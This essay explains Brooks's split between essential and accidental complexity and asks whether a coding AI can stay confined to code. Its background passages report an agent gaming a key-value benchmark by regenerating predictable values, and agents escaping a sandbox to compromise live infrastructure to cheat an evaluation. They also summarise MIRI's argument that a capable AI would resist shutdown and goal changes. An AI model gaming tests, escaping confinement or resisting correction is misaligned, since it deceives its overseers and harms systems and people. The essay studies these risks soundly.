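# Essential and accidental complexity in software, and whether an AI programmer can be confined to code

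## Background: software work and the hope of an AI confined to code

Software engineering is the work of deciding what a program should do, building it, and keeping it useful once people depend on it. Writing code is one part of that work, and practitioners have long argued over how large a part. *No Silver Bullet*, a 1986 essay by the computer scientist Fred Brooks, gives the best-known answer. It divides the difficulty of software into two parts. The essential part is working out the software's concepts, rules and behaviour, whatever language it is later written in. The accidental part is expressing that design in code and making it run. "Accidental" here means incidental, not happening by chance.

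AI systems now write a great deal of code, which gives the old division between essential and accidental complexity a new use. Some researchers fear that very capable AI systems will pursue results in the world by means nobody wanted. An AI that only wrote code might avoid this danger and still do valuable work. Whether this arrangement could last depends on where coding ends and the rest of a programmer's job begins.

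### From a wish to a running program

Suppose a small clinic loses money because patients forget their appointments, and the manager asks a programmer for "something that reminds people". The programmer starts with elicitation, which means finding out the requirements from people and their circumstances. During a morning at the front desk, the programmer learns that patients who get a phone call the day before nearly always come. So the manager and the programmer settle on the requirement that every patient should hear about an appointment the day before. A requirement is a condition that the customer wants to hold in the environment, which is the part of the world where the software will operate and where people judge its effects. Here, the environment is the patients, their phones and the front desk.

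The program can only read the clinic's appointment table and hand text messages to a phone company. It cannot make patients remember their appointments, so the programmer writes a specification, which describes how the software must behave at its interface with the environment in enough detail for a programmer who knows nothing else about that environment. In this case, the specification is that at ten o'clock every weekday morning, the program must send one text message to the phone number listed beside each appointment for the following day.

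Meeting that specification satisfies the requirement only if some environment assertions are true. These are statements about how the environment behaves regardless of what the software does. Here, the number in the table must belong to the patient, the phone company must deliver the text within the hour, and patients must read their texts. If any of these assertions is false, the patient can still forget even though the program meets its specification. In *Correctness, confidence, and context*, a keynote to software engineering researchers, Shaw (2026) places the need and the requirement in "the world" and the system and its specifications in "the machine". Shaw considers the match between requirement and specification particularly hard to establish, because it takes an understanding of both sides.

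Next come the code, perhaps a hundred lines of it, and the tests. One test fills the table with three invented appointments, sets the date to a Tuesday, and checks that the right messages go out. Everything passes. The clinic releases the program, and real patients start to get texts. (Release can fail by itself, even when the code is sound. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty configuration file that caused outages on 8.5 million Windows systems. As Shaw paraphrases the company's first analysis, it had validated the code months before and had released only data that night.)

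A few weeks later the receptionist notices that patients with Monday appointments still fail to turn up. They never get a text because the program does not run on Sundays. The code matches the specification line by line, so it has no bug in the usual sense. Before the problem can be fixed, somebody at the clinic has to decide whether to send the texts on Sundays, when nobody is at the desk to answer replies, or on Fridays, which means giving up on "the day before".

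Then a patient complains because the message named the treatment and the patient shares a phone with family. Nobody had asked for discretion, because everybody at the clinic took it for granted. Discretion was a tacit requirement, one that someone holds or relies on but does not state. Later the clinic adds evening hours and a second site, and a new privacy rule requires it to get consent before texting anyone. Engineers call the rate at which people add, remove or change requirements "requirements volatility".

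In Brooks's terms, choosing between Friday and Sunday and deciding what a message may reveal belong to the essential part of the work. The programming language, the phone company's technical interface and the work of getting the software running on the clinic's computer belong to the accidental part.

### Coding agents in late 2026

A coding agent is an AI system that reads, writes, runs and tests code over many steps with limited human direction. Given the clinic's specification, it would write the program, run the tests, read the error messages and revise until the tests passed. *November Inflection* (2026), an article on the software developer Martin Fowler's website, dates the turning point to November 2025, when Anthropic released Opus 4.5 and OpenAI released GPT-5.2. Its author stopped writing code by hand at about that time, after almost four decades. The best agents can now outdo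 experts on some research code. For a test called FrontierCS 2, Berkeley researchers deleted the key code from 48 published computer science papers and gave agents five hours, without internet access, to write something better than the original. *AI Agents Beat Published Researchers' Code in 28 of 48 Tests* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 5.5 succeeded on 28. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) credits the newer models with helping its engineers complete software migrations that would otherwise have been infeasible. Scores are lower on Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), a benchmark that grades changes by whether they are fit to merge into a real project and gives zero to any solution that fails a blocking criterion. At the benchmark's launch in October, Opus 5.5 scored 45.5% and GPT-6 Astra 42.8%. Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin,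 finds that models still struggle to infer what a user intends and to respect unstated constraints.

### Outcome-steering, and why code looks like a safe place for it

Outcome-steering means choosing actions for their predicted results. The forum post *Steering systems* describes an extreme case: a system that is given a set of available actions and a specification of outcomes, and picks actions that lead to those outcomes better than a smart human could with the same options. Steering in this sense does not require feelings or desires. The chess program Stockfish does it by finding moves that lead towards checkmate, whatever the opponent tries.

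*More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, distinguishes predicting what will happen from steering towards a particular outcome. Two excellent predictors of tomorrow's weather will more or less agree, because there is only one correct answer, whereas excellent generals on opposite sides of a war will steer towards different results. More training and computing power therefore tend to correct a system's predictions, but they do not in themselves correct the outcome it steers towards.

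That gap is one source of the fear. Among these sources, the fullest statement of the fear is *The Problem*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has worked on AI alignment for two decades. MIRI argues that solving problems over a long time horizon is essentially the same as goal-oriented behaviour, so developers cannot easily have the first without the second. In MIRI's view, a very capable system with a slightly wrong goal would treat people who get in its way, and any attempt to change its goal, as obstacles. Shutdown would also be an obstacle, since the system is more likely to achieve almost any goal if it keeps running. It would also have reason to seek money and influence, which help with nearly any goal. MIRI's research leadership puts the chance of human extinction above 90% if governments do not respond aggressively.

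Many people who think about advanced AI do not accept this picture. The engineer Eric Drexler proposed another in his 2018 EA Global talk, *Reframing Superintelligence*, in which AI systems perform services, each with bounded time and resources. His longer report of the same name (Drexler, 2019) adds that an AI can have a narrow task without having narrow knowledge. A coding agent may know a great deal about clinics and still only edit files.

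Confining an AI means limiting the outcomes it steers to a bounded domain, here the code and its tests. The chess engine Stockfish shows why this is appealing. It plays better than any human, but people don't fear it, because it calculates only positions on a board and doesn't consider the people who could switch it off. A confined coding AI would be similar. It would edit code to pass a test or make a program faster, and its plans would not treat people as obstacles or tools. It would also get little practice at predicting people, a skill needed for deception. And someone could inspect the code before it affected anything.

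An AI confined to code can still make bad mistakes. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent assigned to speed up a key-value store, a program that saves values under names and returns them on request. The agent's program achieved a sixfold speedup and passed every correctness test. The benchmark's values were predictable, so the program regenerated them when needed instead of storing them. It is worthless as a product, but the harm is limited to code that its owners can throw away.

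An AI can also escape the boundary meant to confine it. Krentsel and colleagues cite an incident of July 2026 in which agents working on cybersecurity benchmarks escaped their sandbox (the closed computing environment meant to hold them), reached the internet and compromised live infrastructure in an attempt to cheat the evaluation. Stronger confinement might prevent such escapes, since the agents' task was inside the boundary. It would not help if good software required the AI to work outside, because its owners would then have reason to let it out themselves.

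### The argument in five premises

The argument about that second danger runs as follows.

1. The difficulty of building software divides into an essential part and an accidental part.
2. The essential part is large, and better means of expression do not shrink it.
3. The essential part lies outside the code, among users, institutions and changing circumstances.
4. AI automates the accidental part and stops there.
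5. Doing the essential part well requires outcome-steering in the world.

No single author appears to have made the whole argument. The first two premises are Brooks's. The programmer Dan Luu, in the critical essay *Against essential and accidental complexity*, reads Brooks as holding that at least half the difficulty is essential. If so, a tool that removed all the rest could at most double a programmer's output. The third premise belongs to requirements engineering, the study of how to find out and write down what software must do. Shaw draws on that tradition in arguing that much of what decides whether software suits its purpose is never documented, from an expert's unwritten knowledge to cultural norms that the client may be unable to put into words.

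Premise 4 is common in recent writing on AI and programming. Sirqueira and Faciroli (2026), in *The Specification Paradox*, argue that AI moves the complexity of software towards understanding the domain, elicitation and validation, and that good human specifications matter more as code generators become more capable. *From Code-Centric to Intent-Centric Software Engineering* (2026) gives a similar list of difficulties that remain with generative AI, including users' needs, trade-offs and the management of change. The programmer Wes McKinney comes closest to holding the first four premises together. He basically no longer writes code, and finds that agents have removed the accidental difficulty while adding some of their own. Working out what to build was always the hard part, he says, and he does not see how even a flawless coding agent would change that. He thinks the agents' present weaknesses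 may look quaint in two years. But he is writing about productivity and craft, and does not ask what an AI might steer towards.

The closest match for premise 5 is in the alignment literature. The forum post *IABIED Paradigm Confusion and Overconfidence* quotes a MIRI paper, *Misalignment and Catastrophe*, which holds that certain tasks require enough goal-directedness and general capability for the AI to cause a catastrophe if it is misaligned. This claim has a similar form to premise 5, but it is not about software requirements. The post's author has quite different intuitions about which tasks need such an AI, and admits that neither side can explain the disagreement very well.

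Software engineering and AI safety research have had little to do with each other. *AI Safety Subproblems for Software Engineering Researchers* (2023) estimated how many published works considered the safety of high-level machine intelligence, roughly AI at human level or beyond. The estimate was 4 of 7,744 works at four leading software engineering conferences and 225 of 24,731 at four machine learning and data mining conferences. The second rate is about eighteen times the first, but still under one percent.

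### Two rival conclusions

On the first conclusion, people keep the essential part and the AI stays confined. If premise 4 is true, this would happen without any planning, because the AI would be no good at the rest. Otherwise, people could still choose to decide what the software is for and have the AI write it, even if the AI could do both. Something like this already exists. The software architects in the focus group behind *What Will Remain Human in Software Architecture?* (2026) mostly thought of AI as a subcontractor, and allowed it less autonomy in more critical systems. Krentsel and colleagues want people to keep authority over high-stakes judgments for the foreseeable future. But people have to work to maintain such a division. The focus group report describes "fly-by approval", in which an agent asks for confirmation so often that people agree without looking, as they do with cookie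 banners.

The rival conclusion is that confinement fails because the essential part of software work draws the AI into matters outside the code. Suppose the clinic's manager gets tired of answering questions about Sundays and tells the agent to raise attendance and work out the details. The agent could try different wordings on different patients, see who turns up, and keep whatever works. It would then be choosing messages for their predicted effect on people, and its target would be whether patients attend, which is outside the code and its tests.

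This second conclusion depends on premise 5. If that premise is false, an AI might interview the manager, notice the problem with Mondays and write a sound specification without steering anything beyond the document. It could then take over much of the essential part while staying confined. The conclusion also requires premise 4 to be false and any division of labour to fail. Premises 4 and 5 can both be true, but then the AI never takes on the work that would require steering in the world.

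## Essential and accidental difficulty in Brooks's essays

Brooks defended premises 1 and 2 in 1986 and again nine years later, in a reply to his critics. By 1986 computer hardware had improved about a millionfold for its price in thirty years, and managers wanted software costs to fall the same way. But Brooks predicted that within ten years no single development in technology or management would bring even a tenfold improvement in productivity, reliability or simplicity, though a disciplined effort on many fronts should. His prediction depends on how he divides the difficulty of software into essential and accidental parts, and on how large he thinks each part is.

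### Essence and accident

Brooks takes the terms "essence" and "accidents" from Aristotle. He defines essence as "the difficulties inherent in the nature of the software" and accidents as "those difficulties which today attend its production but which are not inherent". The essence of a piece of software is "a construct of interlocking concepts": sets of data, relationships among data items, algorithms, and calls from one part of a program to another. This construct is abstract, because it stays the same however the programmer represents it, but it is also precise and detailed. Building it is the essential part of the work. The accidental tasks are representing it in a programming language and mapping that onto machine language within limits of memory and speed.

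Testing is essential work when it checks whether the concepts are right, and accidental work when it checks whether the code represents them faithfully. Brooks believed that conceptual errors mattered far more than errors in representing the concepts, and he called syntax errors "fuzz" by comparison.

In *Topics*, Aristotle defines an accident as something that may or may not belong to the same thing. A man can sit or stand and still be the same man. Likewise, on Brooks's account, the clinic's reminder program could be written in Python or Java and still be the same conceptual construct. It would be a different construct if the programmer dropped the rule that texts go out the day before.

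The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Essential vs. Accidental Properties* distinguishes two senses of "essential": a property that a thing must have, and a property that defines what the thing is. Brooks needs both senses. He takes a program's concepts to be what the program is, and infers that the difficulty of working them out will always be there. This inference needs support, because something can be central to a program and still become easier to work out. To support it, Brooks argues that software has four inherent properties, which he names complexity, conformity, changeability and invisibility.

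### The four properties

Complexity comes from the number of different parts and the ways they interact. A building may have hundreds of identical windows, but a programmer who notices two similar pieces of code turns them into one subroutine, so a larger program has more different parts. At the clinic, the program might have to account for whether a patient has agreed to texts, shares a phone, and has an appointment just after a day when the clinic is closed. Those three yes-or-no questions make eight cases. The second site and the evening hours bring the total to thirty-two, and somebody has to make sure the program handles them all sensibly. Brooks had estimated in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975), an earlier book on managing large programming projects, that a component of a larger system costs at least three times as much as a stand-alone program with the same function, partly because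 the combinations to test multiply. Physicists get around complexity by building simplified models, but programmers mostly can't, because the details a simple model leaves out are the ones they have to get right.

Conformity is the need to fit in with things that other people have designed. Physicists can hope to find simple laws underlying nature, but Brooks thought programmers could not expect the same of the institutions and systems around a program, which differ only because different people designed them. If the clinic's second site keeps its appointments in an old system that writes the month before the day, the reminder program has to handle both formats, and redesigning the program alone won't remove the difference. Writing the instructions that hand a message to the phone company is accidental work, but if the company refuses messages after nine in the evening, that rule becomes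 part of what the programmer has to design for.

Changeability is the constant pressure to alter software that is already in use. Manufacturers seldom change a car after selling it, and instead put improvements into the next model. People expect to change existing software, partly because it is "pure thought-stuff" and looks cheap to alter. The pressure grows when a program succeeds. A receptionist who likes the reminders will soon want to use them to announce flu vaccinations, and the program may well outlast the computer it first ran on. Brooks describes a software product as embedded in a "cultural matrix of applications, users, laws, and machine vehicles", all of which keep changing.

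Invisibility means that software has no natural picture. A building occupies space, so a floor plan can represent it, and anyone reading the plan can spot a room without a door. A programmer drawing software needs several diagrams laid on top of one another, such as one for the order of the steps, one for the movement of data and one for which parts depend on which. A diagram of the reminder program's steps could look complete without showing that Monday's patients get no text.

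Conformity and changeability plainly involve the world outside the program, but Brooks counts all four properties as essential.

### Three improvements that removed accidents

Brooks next argues that the improvements that had helped programmers most had all removed accidental difficulties. The greatest was the high-level language. Programmers had once written in terms of the machine's bits, registers and branches, and a high-level language let them write in terms of the operations and data types they had in mind. Brooks says most observers credited it with at least a fivefold gain in productivity. He also saw a limit to this gain, because a language can at most supply every construct that the programmer imagines.

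Time-sharing let many people use one computer at once and get quick replies. Under the older batch system, a programmer handed in a job and had forgotten some of the details by the time the result came back. The benefit of faster replies has a limit, because people do not notice delays below about a tenth of a second.

Unix and Interlisp were the first widely used unified programming environments. Such environments gave programs common file formats, shared libraries and ways to feed one program's output into another, so programs that could always have worked together in principle could now do so easily.

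The history is plausible, but Brooks gives no measurements, only what "most observers" thought. Time-sharing also fits his scheme less neatly than he suggests. He says the worst effect of slow replies may have been that programmers lost their grasp of a complex system. If so, faster replies helped them think, and some of the hours saved must have been hours of essential work, even though the slow replies were an accidental difficulty.

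### How much a better tool can gain

Suppose a project takes 100 hours, and a share *a* of that effort is accidental. A new tool lets people do the accidental work *s* times faster and leaves the rest as it was. The project now takes 100(1 − *a*) hours for the essential part and 100*a*/*s* hours for the accidental part. Dividing the old time by the new time gives the overall gain:

gain = 1 / ((1 − *a*) + *a*/*s*)

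As *s* grows, *a*/*s* shrinks towards zero, and the gain approaches 1/(1 − *a*) without passing it. The modern version of Amdahl's law, as given in *Amdahl's Law in the Multicore Era* (Hill and Marty, 2007), is the same formula. Computer designers use it to work out how much one faster component can speed up a whole computation. Brooks writes only that the time for a task is the sum of each component's frequency multiplied by the time it takes, but he draws the same limit from this.

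If half the work in a 100-hour project is accidental and a tool makes that half ten times faster, the project takes 50 + 5 = 55 hours, a gain of about 1.8 times. If the accidental work took no time, 50 hours would remain and the gain would be 2 times. For a tenfold gain, the project would have to shrink to 10 hours, so at least 90 of the 100 hours would have to be accidental. Brooks gets his threshold of nine-tenths from this calculation.

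| Accidental share of effort | Tool 2 times faster | Tool 10 times faster | Tool 100 times faster | Tool takes no time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.11 | 1.22 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 1.82 | 1.98 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 1.82 | 5.26 | 9.17 | 10 |

The formula also implies that if high-level languages made programmers five times as productive by removing accidental work alone, at least four-fifths of the earlier effort was accidental. That agrees with Brooks's view that accidental difficulties used to dominate. The same arithmetic explains why he expected successive tools to disappoint. Once the project has dropped from 100 hours to 55, only 5 of those hours are accidental, so a similar tool can save at most 5 more. Brooks made much the same point about Ada, a language with many admirers in the 1980s, saying that the big gain had come from the first move away from machine code. He was more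 hopeful about object-oriented programming, which builds programs from units that combine data with the operations on it. But it could bring a tenfold gain only if the remaining work of specifying types made up nine-tenths of the job, which he doubted.

This calculation assumes that the essential part takes as long as before. If the tool also halved the 50 essential hours, the project would take 25 + 5 = 30 hours, and the gain would be 3.3, well past the supposed limit of 2. The arithmetic is correct, but the essential share and this assumption can be disputed. Critics such as Luu, in *Against essential and accidental complexity*, reject Brooks's use of the arithmetic.

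People still make the same calculation. An O'Reilly article estimates that writing code takes up about 20% of a developer's job, and concludes that perfect code generation would bring only a 20% speedup. (Saving 20% of the time would actually increase output by 25%.) But the 20% figure is not an estimate of Brooks's accidental share, because a developer who is typing may also be working out what the program should do, and one who is fixing a crash may be doing purely accidental work.

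In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied what happens when AI speeds up one part of a programmer's job. They used data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, and compared each developer who took up an AI tool with a similarly active developer from a year earlier. Agents that work alongside the developer raised the number of lines written by 741%. Pull requests, which are proposals to merge a set of changes into a project, rose by 65%, and releases by only 20%. The economists attribute the smaller increases to the later stages of the work, which people still have to do. In their model, even unlimited automation of one stage brings a finite gain.

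These results fit the arithmetic behind the bound well. They are weaker evidence for Brooks's view that what remains is essential, because the human work in the later stages includes reviewing and releasing code, and some of that is accidental by his definition. The figures also imply roughly seven times as many lines of code per release, so some of the extra code may be longer code for the same product.

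### Artificial intelligence, automatic programming and proof

Brooks considered artificial intelligence in 1986 and expected no revolution from it. He borrowed two definitions from the computer scientist David Parnas. One is broad: AI is the use of computers on problems that only human intelligence could previously solve. The other is a particular technique, in which programmers study human experts and write down their rules of thumb. Under the broad definition Brooks found no common technology that he could apply to programming. He could not see speech recognition making much difference, for instance, and it is easy to see why. A programmer who dictates code still has to know what to dictate. The hard thing about building software, in the wording of the essay's 1995 reprint, is "deciding what to say, not saying it". (The technical report of September 1986 has "deciding what one wants to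 say".)

Brooks was more hopeful about expert systems, programs that draw conclusions from a stock of rules supplied by specialists. He imagined one that advised programmers on testing. It would start as something like a pilot's checklist and later offer suggestions suited to the program being tested. Its main value would be to give inexperienced programmers the accumulated wisdom of the best ones, and he thought the gap between best and average practice was very wide. The obstacle was getting the rules, which required experts who knew why they did things and could explain it clearly.

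Brooks's remark about deciding and saying is a good argument against expecting much from tools that help people say things. It does not apply to a machine that could help with the deciding, and the broad definition of AI would cover such a machine. Brooks was judging the techniques of his day, and he does not try to prove in the essay that no computer could do essential work. Evidence for premise 4, that AI automates only the accidental part, will have to come from somewhere else.

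Automatic programming meant generating a program from a statement of the problem. People had been expecting it for almost forty years, and Parnas thought the name had always been a flattering term for programming in a higher-level language than those available at the time. He argued that in most cases the user had to specify the method of solution, not just the problem. Brooks allowed some exceptions, such as generators for sorting programs and systems for integrating differential equations. In those areas, a few parameters describe the problem, many methods of solution already exist, and explicit rules govern the choice among them. Brooks found it hard even to imagine how the technique could spread to ordinary software.

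Automatic programming has spread anyway. A coding agent can turn a plain-English description of the clinic's reminders into a working program without a library of ready-made solutions for clinics. Brooks failed to imagine this. His larger claim can hold despite the mistake, because somebody still has to decide what the description should contain, but the difficulty of automatic programming no longer supports it.

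Program verification is the use of mathematical proof to show that a program meets its specification. Brooks thought it would be very important for software like the secure core of an operating system. He did not expect it to save labour, since proofs took so much work that people had verified only a few substantial programs, and proofs can contain errors too. His more serious objection was that even a perfect proof establishes only that the program meets its specification, and much of the work of building a program is finding the faults in the specification. A proof of the clinic's first program would have succeeded, but Monday's patients would still have received no reminder.

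### Brooks's remedies

If the essential part takes most of the time, people should work on that. Brooks recommends four ways to do so, and the most radical is to buy software instead of building it. A $100,000 product cost only about as much as one programmer for a year, was available immediately, and shared its development cost among all its customers. Brooks noted that companies had refused to buy standard payroll programs in the 1950s and 1960s because their needs were too specialized. By the 1980s they were buying them readily because computers had become cheaper, although neither the programs nor the needs had changed much. The owner of a $2 million machine could afford another $250,000 for a custom payroll program, but the owner of a $50,000 machine could not, and changed the payroll procedure to suit the package. Customers can therefore reduce the essential work by adapting their procedures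 to existing software.

Brooks also recommends rapid prototyping, because he thinks the hardest single part of building software is deciding precisely what to build. Clients do not know what they want, he says, and have almost never thought about it in the necessary detail. He considers it impossible for them to specify a modern product completely and correctly before they have tried some versions of it. A prototype performs the main functions and skips exceptional cases, so a client can find out early whether the idea is any good. If Brooks is right, the common practice of settling a specification, taking bids and then building cannot work well, however skilled the programmers are.

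Brooks recommended that programmers grow software in steps instead of building it all to a plan. Following a proposal by Harlan Mills, they would first get a system running that does almost nothing, with empty stand-ins for most of its parts, and then fill in the parts one by one. Brooks found that his students' teams could produce much more complex systems in four months this way than by building to a plan. His last recommendation was to find and train great designers, whom he thought nearly ten times better than average ones. He wanted organizations to identify them early, give them mentors and reward them as generously as great managers. Companies spent a good deal on finding future managers, but he knew of none that put as much effort into designers.

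The support for these remedies is uneven. Brooks's students are a small sample, and when he says that "study after study" found large differences between designers, he does not describe the studies. Still, the remedies show that he thought the essential work could be reduced. Buying a package avoids much of it, and an early prototype saves the time people would have spent building the wrong thing.

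### The 1995 reply

Many readers missed this and thought Brooks had declared the essential difficulties hopeless. He answered them in *"No Silver Bullet" Refired* (1995), a chapter added to the anniversary edition of *The Mythical Man-Month*. Some of the confusion came from the word "accidental", by which he meant only "incidental". He also did not look down on accidental work. He followed the writer Dorothy Sayers, who held that all creative activity includes forming an idea, carrying it out in a real medium, and interacting with the people who use the result.

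Brooks wrote that the truth of his central argument depends on how much of the total effort goes into crafting the concepts and how much into representing them accurately, which is a question of fact. Repairs count toward either part, depending on whether the flaw is conceptual, such as an exception the programmer failed to think of, or one of representation, such as a mistake in allocating memory. He gave it as his opinion, "and that is all", that the accidental part, representation, had fallen to about half of the total or less. He invited others to correct the estimate and thought that measurement could in principle settle it. He noted that nobody on either side had put the accidental part as high as nine-tenths.

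The limit of 2 that people often attribute to Brooks therefore rests on one experienced man's guess about the mid-1990s. His argument against a tenfold gain requires only that the accidental share be below nine-tenths. The guess is useful but far from conclusive evidence that the essential part is large, and we can't infer from it the essential share in a year when agents write much of the code.

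With a year left in his ten-year prediction, Brooks thought it was holding up. He had asked people in the industry about productivity, and their impressions varied. Capers Jones believed that structured methods had brought a threefold gain between equivalent programs written ten years apart, and Ed Yourdon saw people getting a fivefold improvement from workstations and software tools. Tom DeMarco had seen no organization achieve a tenfold gain, even from all the new techniques together. Brooks concluded that if his forecast was wrong, it was too optimistic.

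Brooks replied most carefully to David Harel, whose 1992 paper he considered the most careful analysis of the essay. Harel imagined Brooks publishing the same argument in 1952, when programmers struggled with small programs. Over the next 25 years such programs became at least ten times easier to write, so the argument would have looked foolish. Brooks replied that nobody could have made it in 1952, because accidental difficulties obviously took up a major part of the work then. He also disputed Harel's history, saying that by 1955 people were building business programs that took 50 to 100 person-years. The reply is fair, but it means that the argument holds only for a particular date, and that whoever makes it has to judge correctly, at the time, which difficulties will turn out to be removable.

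The chapter's most important concession is that people can ease each of the essential difficulties of software, although Brooks still maintained that complexity, conformity, changeability and invisibility are inherent. He enthusiastically agreed with Brad Cox, who wanted programmers to assemble software from interchangeable components and so avoid designing whole layers of it. He also conceded that not all the complexity in a program's concepts is inevitable. Some of it comes from the program's own data structures and algorithms, and much of the rest from the organization that the program serves. One of his correspondents, the management consultant Lars Sodahl, thought that most of the complexity in such programs was a symptom of badly functioning organizations, and that a program which modelled it faithfully would only "conserve the mess". If he was right, the best way to simplify some programs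 is to reorganize the organizations they serve.

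## Objections to the distinction and to its use as a limit

Brooks could be right that the difficulty of software has an essential and an accidental part (premise 1) and still be wrong about how far better tools can reduce that difficulty. Premise 2 is the stronger claim that the essential part is large and that better means of expression do not shrink it. The objections from David Harel, Brad Cox and Dan Luu all weaken premise 2 more than premise 1, although Harel and Luu meant to challenge both.

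### Harel's essay of 1952

In *Biting the silver bullet*, Harel (1992) accepted most of Brooks's specific points but thought his forecast too gloomy. He also argued against separating essence from accident at all, with a thought experiment that moves Brooks's essay back to 1952. The programs he considered would take only 100 or 200 lines in a modern language, but programmers then found them as hard as later teams found large systems. An observer in 1952 could have called most of that difficulty essential, yet such programs became ten times easier to write over the next 25 years.

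Brooks replied that accidental difficulties were too obvious in 1952 for anyone to make the argument, and that some programs were already large. About eight programmers had written a complex program for the Univac computer processing the 1950 census. By 1957, an air-defence system of 75,000 instructions was running at 30 sites, so progress since then can't all have been on small programs.

The thought experiment has a weakness that Brooks did not mention. A tenfold gain over 25 years is about 2.5 times per decade, so a forecast of no tenfold gain within ten years could have come true even in 1952. Harel thought ten years too short a period, and Brooks granted that a tenfold gain over 40 years would be "hardly magical". Luu noticed a problem with that concession. However long it takes, removing accidental work can produce a tenfold gain by itself only if that work is at least nine-tenths of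 the total. If it is less, part of the gain would have to come from easier essential work or from a change in the kind of work people do.

Brooks's reply also does not answer Harel's best point. People often recognize an accidental difficulty only after a tool has removed it, although programmers in 1952 did know that machine code was a nuisance. Luu's example is Microsoft in the late 1990s, where some 1,400 developers were working on Windows 2000. Their version control system, which tracked everyone's changes, did not support separate branches of the code, so they copied the entire source code and merged the copies by hand. The whole team could merge only about 100 changes on a good day. A manager at the time might easily have blamed this slow pace on the inherent complexity of a huge system.

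Harel proposed better diagrams as a remedy and reported that suitable visual notations had improved the quality and speed of engineers' thinking. Brooks shared his enthusiasm for diagrams as aids to thought. If they are right, a better means of expression shrinks the essential part at least a little, and the second half of premise 2 is false as stated.

### Cox's market in components

In *What if there's a Silver Bullet... And the Competition Gets it First?*, Cox argues that programmers design far too much from scratch. He compares them to a gunsmith he watched at Colonial Williamsburg, a historical site in Virginia, filing a wood screw by hand from an iron rod. Plumbers don't work like that, because they can buy pumps and thermostats without caring how anyone made them. Cox wanted a similar market in small software components, and he expected customers to force the change, as they had with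 guns. That change took half a century, and the US War Department kept supporting interchangeable parts even though they were at first far more expensive than hand-fitted ones.

A component can save essential work as well as typing. Suppose the clinic's programmer finds one that contains the public holidays and the rules for moving a date to the previous working day. The clinic still has to decide whether it wants Monday's reminders to go out on Friday, but nobody there has to work out what happens when Friday is a holiday, because the component's designer has already done that for every customer.

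Brooks welcomed Cox's proposal but was less sure how well reuse would work in practice. Ed Yourdon estimated that a reusable component takes twice the effort of one written for a single use. Brooks put it at three times, so the extra effort is recovered only on the third use. Programmers also have to learn what is available, and some libraries of the time had over 3,000 members, many of which needed 10 to 20 settings. Cox, whose company sold components, admitted that they were hard to design, document and keep working on new hardware.

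Much of what Cox wanted now exists, and a good deal of it is free. That poses a problem for the limit of 2, because a programmer who uses somebody else's design may spend fewer hours on essential work.

### Luu's uncounted tasks

Luu goes further in *Against essential and accidental complexity*, arguing that nobody can state a limit on productivity without knowing about all the tasks that people don't attempt because their tools make them too laborious. The complexity of those tasks may be almost entirely accidental, and no estimate of how programmers spend their effort includes them.

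He gives two examples from his own job. In one, he had to sort through about a terabyte of logs, the records programs keep of their activity. He wrote a script to copy the files from many machines at once, then spent a few minutes writing a short program to parse them, using an existing library to recognize patterns in the text. In 1986 he would have had to write all the parsing code by hand, and he thinks he would have been lucky to finish in an hour. The copying script would have taken more than ten times as long to write as it did. He considers even the modern version of the task nearly all accidental, because an ordinary search tool would have done the job without new code if the log format had been more uniform.

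Luu's other example was a set of questions about how efficiently his company's software used its computers. The data ran to about 100 petabytes. A single query took roughly a year of processor time, but many processors shared the work, so it finished in minutes. Writing a query took him less than five minutes. He calculates that running one in five minutes in 1986 would have taken ten Cray-2 supercomputers, and only 27 were ever made, according to a source he cites. A consumer software company would not have tried to collect the data then. Luu estimates that the essential part was under 1% of the complexity he dealt with, and arguably zero for some queries. If we apply that estimate to hours of work, Brooks's formula allows a gain of more than 100 times.

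A made-up case shows why Luu's point undermines the limit. Suppose programmers spend all their time on projects that each take 50 essential hours and 50 accidental ones. They know of another project that would take 10 essential hours and 9,990 accidental ones, but nobody attempts it. Then a tool makes accidental work 100 times faster. An ordinary project now takes 50.5 hours, a speedup of just under 2 times. The neglected one would take about 110 hours, a speedup of about 91 times, and people start doing it. A survey of working hours before the tool arrived would not have revealed the larger speedup.

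Luu's objection therefore refutes the limit as a forecast of what programmers will be able to achieve. The limit still applies to today's work. If half of that work is accidental, and the essential half takes as long as before, people can do it at most twice as fast. This may matter to managers who want the same software sooner, but it is little help in predicting what software people will build next.

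### What is left of the distinction

Luu must be able to roughly separate essential from accidental work to claim that less than 1% of a task was essential. But he also attacks the distinction directly. Brooks thought that buying software could reduce the essential work, and that new programming languages could now remove only the accidental difficulty that was left. Luu's counterexample is a language that comes with a library for recognizing patterns in text. The library saves a programmer the same thinking whether it comes with the language or is downloaded separately, so there is no sharp line between what a language saves and what a purchase saves.

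This is a good argument against sorting tools into two kinds, but it doesn't show that work can't be sorted that way. The clinic has to choose between Friday and Sunday regardless of whether its program is in Python or Java, and that choice has little in common with fixing a missing bracket.

A more serious problem is that Brooks and Luu would classify the same hour of work differently. Luu calls the irregular log formats accidental, since somebody could have made them uniform. But they are a case of conformity, which Brooks counts as essential. A programmer who has to read the logs by this afternoon must take the formats as given, even though the company that produces them could change them. Luu quotes the programmer Michael Feathers: "One person's essential complexity is another person's accidental complexity." People who want to measure the essential and accidental shares first have to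 say what they are treating as fixed.

Luu's estimate is also a poor guide to software in general. He was asking his own questions about his company's machines, so he had no manager to interview and no patients to consider. He acknowledges that the accidental share varies by domain. Berry, a computer scientist at the University of Waterloo, reaches nearly the opposite view. He examined a variety of programming methods and tools and found that each has one step so painful that programmers habitually put it off, generally because that step has to deal with the requirements. If that is right, a new method may move the essential difficulty without removing it. But Berry's evidence is about which steps are painful, and those steps may not take much time.

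### What hours of work can show

Brooks thought people could measure what share of effort is accidental, which is easy to confuse with how much complexity in the finished program is accidental. The blog post *Essence and accident in language model-assisted coding* argues that coding assistants do not reduce accidental complexity, because they generate the same code that programmers would have written. That may be true of the code, but writing it can still take much less effort.

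The share of time developers spend writing code is the easiest thing to measure. Dubach (2026) puts it at 25–35% of the software development process, somewhat more than the 20% in the O'Reilly article. By Dubach's figures, doubling coding speed would raise output by 14% to 21%, and reducing coding time to nothing would raise it by 33% to 54%.

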